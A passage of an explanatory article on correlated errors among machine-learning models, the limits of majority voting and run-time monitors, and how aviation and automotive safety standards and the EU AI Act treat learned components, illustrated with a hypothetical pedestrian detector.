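Shared errors also make a language model less reliable at judging another model's answers. If both choose the same wrong option, the judge marks it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

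The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the firms had the same job description. Still, applying elsewhere gives little protection against a mistake that most of the models make.

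### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

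Majority voting did better than a typical model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. The best model alone did better than the vote, but choosing it requires already knowing which model is best.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions (a measure called Cov), which the researchers take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of the questions. Cov is therefore a poor measure of collective knowledge when there are many models and few possible answers.

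Checking for disagreement let fewer wrong answers through here than majority voting did. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A law firm that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore accept at most 5 wrong ones, compared with 48 under majority voting. But its lawyers would have to examine the other 200 or more questions, including 162 that the majority got right.

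Some of the hardest questions weren't fair tests. Two depended on a document that the models didn't receive, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

### When several models are worth more than one

For a group of n voters whose errors have an average correlation of γ, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the equivalent number of independent voters as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

This number never exceeds 1/γ, however large the group. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, thirty answers are worth 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are typically worth only 1.1 to 1.3, so mixing models helps a little.

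The formula describes how much the vote share varies, but the result of a vote also depends on the form of the answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers scatter over many values. For *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues asked five models what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Two models gave the correct amount, $53,892.27, and the others gave three different wrong amounts, so the right answer would have won with two votes out of five. Wrong answers have less room to scatter on a multiple-choice question, and even less in detection, because every detector that misses a pedestrian gives the same wrong answer.

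Choosing models for their differences can reduce shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similarly 38 language models write by testing how well a file compressor could use patterns in one model's text to shorten another's. They also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The pairs most similar by the compression measure averaged 0.167, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Sorting pairs by similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing about their shared errors.

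Tieman and Markou set the chance level for each question by how often the other models chose the same wrong answer. This makes comparisons between pairs of models fairer, but it excludes from the measure the errors that nearly all models share, which do the most damage to a vote. Even the most diverse pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance.

Studies agree less about whether mixing models from different companies helps. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company matched more often, but only by two to seven percentage points. The study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, and the Colombian study found that models resembled those of similar ability more than those from the same company. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of models one vote, so that a large family of near-copies can't dominate.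 This should help when families differ in size and their members share more errors with each other than with outsiders.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) found in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* that groups of image classifiers with different designs made more varied predictions than groups built in other ways. The company with the pedestrian detectors could also train each detector on photographs from a different source, labeled by annotators with different instructions. It would still need to measure separately how often the detectors miss the same wheelchair users.

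### Recovery blocks and acceptance tests

A recovery block is another classic way to use several versions of a program. Instead of running them all and voting, the system runs one at a time and checks each result with an acceptance test:

```
save the current state
for each version, starting with the preferred one:
    run it and apply the acceptance test
    if the result passes, use it and stop
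    otherwise restore the saved state
report a failure
```

Monitoring works well if checking a result is easier than producing it. A program that calculates square roots can square its answer and compare the result with the input. This test doesn't rely on another version's answer, so it can catch an error even if every version would make the same one.

A pedestrian detector has no comparable test. The car could reject a reported pedestrian who is ten metres tall or floats above the road. But when the detector misses somebody, its output is the same as for an empty street. Engineers therefore replace the acceptance test with a run-time monitor, which estimates whether the network is likely to be right.

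### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest monitor is a confidence threshold. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities, so the system can reject any answer with a probability below, say, 90%. But those probabilities depend on what the network learned. If it scores "no pedestrian" at 5 and "pedestrian" at 1, "no pedestrian" gets a probability of 98% and the answer passes the threshold, even if somebody is there.

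Another kind of monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. For instance, it can record the usual range of activity in each layer during training and raise an alarm when a new picture produces activity outside that range. This is useful because, as *TERMon* (2026) notes, networks can give confident answers even for inputs far outside their training data.

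Any monitor can flag a correct result or miss a wrong one, and a stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would give a car that analyses 30 pictures a second 18 false alarms a minute. For a monitor that checks a language model's answer as it appears, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor flags any step of a safe answer. A monitor that made 100 independent checks per answer, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would stop 63% of safe answers.

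*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests a combination of three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. One detects conditions outside the system's intended use, one detects unfamiliar images, and one detects signs that this particular network is likely to err. About 20% of the test images caused an error, and together the monitors rejected about half of those.

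The monitors caught half of the errors, and none of them caught the other half. They also reduced availability by about 0.3, because they rejected many images that the network had handled correctly. Rejecting three images in ten at random would have removed about 30% of the errors, so the monitors' improvement over random rejection was much smaller than one half.

Run-time monitors can also check for unfair treatment. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that compare each new case with similar past cases and raise an alarm if the decisions differ. A lender could use one without access to the model's weights, and it would check only actual applicants. Like the earlier checks of individual fairness, such a monitor misses mistakes that affect similar applicants equally.

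### A confident error on a familiar street

Whether a monitor catches a detector's failure to recognise a wheelchair user depends partly on the cause of the failure. If the training photographs contained no wheelchairs, the new image may differ enough from them to trigger an alarm. The monitor may still miss the error, because the wheelchair may occupy only a few per cent of an otherwise ordinary street scene.

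Suppose the training photographs included many wheelchair users but, as in the earlier example, the annotators had marked only people "walking or standing". A new picture of a wheelchair user would resemble the training photographs, and the detector would confidently leave the person unmarked because training rewarded that answer. Two more detectors trained with the same labels would probably do the same. The error would then pass the confidence threshold, the check for unfamiliar inputs and the vote.

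A monitor trained to predict the detector's mistakes would accept this one too if its examples came from the same annotators.

### Checks that don't depend on the training data

A distance sensor can catch this error because it doesn't need to recognise a person. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, receives reflections from a wheelchair user as it would from any other solid object. The company could program the car to brake whenever a solid object in its path is too close, even if the camera network detects nothing. If the sensor missed 2% of obstacles, independently of the network's misses, it would miss about one of the 60 wheelchair users the network overlooked.

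The rule works because engineers can specify "something solid within 20 metres" using measurements, which they can't do for "pedestrian". However, the car may also brake unnecessarily for a drifting cardboard box. And if the company feeds the lidar data into a second network trained on the same annotators' labels, that network may also fail to detect wheelchair users.

Rules can check language models in the same way when part of an answer has a definite test. Herambourg and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes online calculators, compared five models' answers with the output of ordinary calculator programs. The models answered only 45% to 63% of 500 problems correctly, and their errors were correlated, with coefficients of roughly 0.40 to 0.65. A calculator can catch a wrong sum even if all five models agree on it, but a person or another program must first choose the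 right formula and enter the right numbers.

A program could catch some errors in legal answers by checking their citations. In the Colombian study, only about half of the laws and other legal rules that models cited in written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. The program could look up each citation in an official register and reject the invented ones, but it would accept a real law cited for the wrong point.

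## What do safety standards now ask of learned components?

Regulators and customers expect companies that make safety-related systems for cars or aircraft to provide the evidence that published standards describe, so a company doesn't decide alone which of these methods are enough. Standards bodies wrote the older standards for programs that people develop from requirements, and are still working out what to add for components that learn from data.

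### From requirement to test in DO-178C

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011 as *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Developers who follow it work down the V from system requirements to code, and keep records that link the items at each stage to those at the next. A simple landing-gear warning might go through these stages:

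1. The system requirement is to warn the pilot if the aircraft is about to land with its gear up.
2. The high-level software requirement is to turn on the warning whenever the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down.
3. The low-level requirement is to compare the height with 500, read the gear switch and set a warning flag if both conditions hold.
4. The source code is a single "if" statement.
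5. The tests come from the requirements. At 499 feet with the gear up, the warning should be on, and at 501 feet it should be off.

Engineers then measure how much of the code these tests exercise. DO-178C requires statement coverage for software at Level C, adds decision coverage at Level B, and adds MC/DC at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Measuring coverage is partly a way to find behaviour without a requirement, because if no test executes a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

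Suppose a network has to find the runway in a camera picture. Its inference code fits DO-178C well, because engineers can require the program to multiply certain matrices and test that it does. But no requirement explains why one of its five million weights is 0.37 and not 0.41. The developers could declare the weights to be the low-level requirements, and the code would match them perfectly. Reviewers would then have to confirm that the weights meet the higher-level requirement to find runways, which no one can do by reading five million numbers. Code coverage won't reveal whether the network has learned to rely on the trees beside the training runways, since a single picture can execute every line.

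*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from the engineering body SAE International, examines how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for safety-critical AI. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the problem to basing development on data rather than requirements. In *WG-114*, EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI. That explanation is weaker, because the link to requirements is missing even when a network's behavior is perfectly repeatable.

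### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508's treatment of random and systematic failures to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and higher levels call for stricter methods, up to MC/DC for individual software units. As in DO-178C, developers trace safety requirements down to code, so a network's weights cause the same difficulty.

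The standard also concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. If the hypothetical pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user because its training images contained few wheelchair users, the miss is hard to call a malfunction, since the processor worked and the code did the intended arithmetic.

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. A hazard can come from an insufficient specification, such as the instruction to mark only people "walking or standing", or from insufficient performance, such as poor detection after training on too few examples. Either insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, in this case a wheelchair user in the road.

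Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting its use. To find unknown hazards, they test varied scenarios, drive long distances and study data from vehicles in use. A hazard involving wheelchair users, for example, remains unknown until somebody thinks of it or encounters it. ISO 21448 therefore describes learned errors better than ISO 26262 does, but it can't guarantee that a search will find them.

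### Where the new documents stand

For cars, the main new document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. ISO already lists it as due for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* as the first of a planned series of full standards.

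The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives companies an early view of what the agency may expect but is not definitive guidance. According to EASA (2026), the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and published a proposed third version of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. The third version adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. In September, EASA still described both documents as proposals. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the new rules, bases them on the 2024 concept paper.

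SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and plans supporting reports for mid-2027.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risks and available methods across industries, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set them. Its first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is for the requirements, and two further parts are for guidance and examples.

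### Defining where the system should work

EASA's concept paper and ISO/PAS 8800 are practical examples of this approach. EASA calls its version learning assurance, and Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on unseen operational data.

Developers start by describing the learned component's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. For a camera system, EASA suggests parameters such as brightness, contrast, blur from vibration, weather and time of year. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Developers can limit the component to conditions in which it performs well enough. Specialists have to review whether the list of conditions is correct and complete.

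This domain partially specifies the inputs even when engineers can't write a formula for "runway" or "pedestrian". However, an earlier version of *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* argues that developers get no further guidance on how to define such domains, and proposes its own method. ISO includes a similar step, in which developers refine the definition of the input space while deriving safety requirements.

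### Checking the data

EASA expects developers to write requirements for the data as well as for the system. These cover the data's origin, accuracy, labelling, relevance and protection from corruption, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The data must also be complete and representative of the operating domain, including the diversity of users where that matters, such as different accents in a speech system.

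One suggested check divides the domain into boxes and counts the examples in each. Suppose the company testing the pedestrian detector uses five levels of light, four kinds of weather and ten distances, which makes 200 boxes. Its 10,000 test images would average 50 per box, so the data might look complete. If the company adds wheelchair use as a parameter, the 200 boxes for people on foot average 49 images each, and the 200 for wheelchair users average one. Even if each wheelchair image were equally likely to fall in any of the wheelchair boxes, about 73 of them would be empty.

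Counting boxes measures coverage much better than counting lines of code or active neurons, because engineers can understand what each box represents. But it reveals the shortage only if someone has listed wheelchair use. EASA also suggests plotting the data in two or three dimensions and looking for clusters and gaps. Citing MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, EASA says that completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

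Developers must also write and review the annotation requirements, then check the labels against the data requirements. If the company's requirement is to mark people "walking or standing", images with unmarked wheelchair users can pass this check. ISO lists dataset validation separately from dataset verification. Verification usually means comparing the data with written requirements, while validation usually means comparing it with the intended use, so validation gives reviewers a better chance of noticing the faulty requirement.

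EASA treats unfairness to people partly as a separate, ethical matter. It asks developers to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias where that bias could harm performance or safety. It suggests they comply by raising awareness among everyone involved, through measures such as policies, procedures or controls. Disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group, would provide much stronger evidence.

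### Evidence about unseen inputs

The test set has to stay separate from the training data. Developers use it first to verify the trained model and again to verify the inference model, the version prepared for the target device. The second test can catch errors from rounding or conversion that testing the original model would miss.

EASA also refers to generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on unseen data than on the data already examined. One simple bound applies to n independent test cases drawn from the operational profile. With 95% confidence,

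$$\text{true error rate}\;\le\;\text{test error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

For the detector's 10,000 images, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so its true overall miss rate is at most about 2.8%. For the 200 wheelchair users alone, the term is 8.7 points and the limit is about 39%. Developers therefore need to calculate a separate limit for each group that matters.

### Monitoring in use

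Both documents also cover work after release. EASA expects requirements for monitoring performance, detecting inputs that are outside the operating domain or unlike the training data, and recording data for later safety assessments and accident investigations. ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data, new risk assessments, and retraining and reapproving a model.

The company would have to record more than the detector's outputs, because those alone would not show that the detector had missed a wheelchair user. Recordings of sudden braking by the driver, or of solid objects that only the lidar detected, could reveal the miss.

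### What remains of the conventional methods

EASA adds a second V for learning inside the usual V of system development, and draws the combined process as a W. Ordinary software still follows its existing process. ISO also builds on existing standards, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficient performance. It considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself for some AI technology.

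| Conventional method | Role for a system with a learned component |
|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code | Stays for ordinary software; requirements for the operating domain and data supplement it for learned behaviour |
| Code coverage | Stays for ordinary software; checks of data coverage do a similar job for learned behaviour |
| Testing against requirements | Stays, with an independent, labelled test set |
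| Review of requirements that trace to nothing above them | Stays, and extends to requirements that arise from the data and training |
| Redundancy | Stays as a design option |
| Monitoring in use | Expands to cover unfamiliar inputs and changes in the data |

The fourth row comes directly from aviation practice. Developers who add a requirement during training, such as cropping all pictures a certain way, have to pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. A rule that discarded boxes of unusual shape could reach a safety reviewer this way, if the developers recognised it as a requirement.

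### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers fairness as well as safety. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, and must have statistical properties that suit the people the system is intended to be used on. The 2024 text also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases where they need it to detect and correct bias, since comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them.

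Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and reinforce the bias.

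The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

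Articles 10 and 15 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, EU lawmakers must take the articles' requirements into account in the rules for each sector, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response for aviation. The invented lender would therefore have to follow Article 10 itself, while the pedestrian detector's company would meet similar requirements only through vehicle rules. The Act doesn't specify group or individual fairness, so the lender would still have to justify its choice.

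### How much evidence is enough

These documents require many kinds of evidence but rarely specify how much. For example, they require "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, which could mean 20 wheelchair users in a test or 2,000. ISO acknowledges this and explains that applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for it to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk.

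ISO asks developers to make an assurance argument, often called a safety case, for each project. They state a claim about safety, break it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. A draft of ISO's specification also requires them to explain, at certain points, why an assumption, a step in the reasoning or a piece of evidence deserves confidence.

This approach can turn a vague requirement into a calculation. Suppose the company claims that its detector misses fewer than 2% of wheelchair users. By the rule of three, it needs about 150 independent cases without a miss to support that claim. The detector actually missed 60 of 200, which refutes the claim even though no standard has specified a sample size.

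Defenders of safety cases can also point out that the older standards are less precise than they look. Engineers know they can stop testing when they reach full MC/DC coverage, but nobody can convert that coverage into a failure rate.

The reply is convincing about sample size but less so about the choice of claims. The company decides which groups of pedestrians to mention and what miss rate to accept, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the product. In June 2026, ISO began work on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which may give reviewers a common basis for judging the numbers. Reviewers would still have to ask which groups the company considered and how it searched for others.
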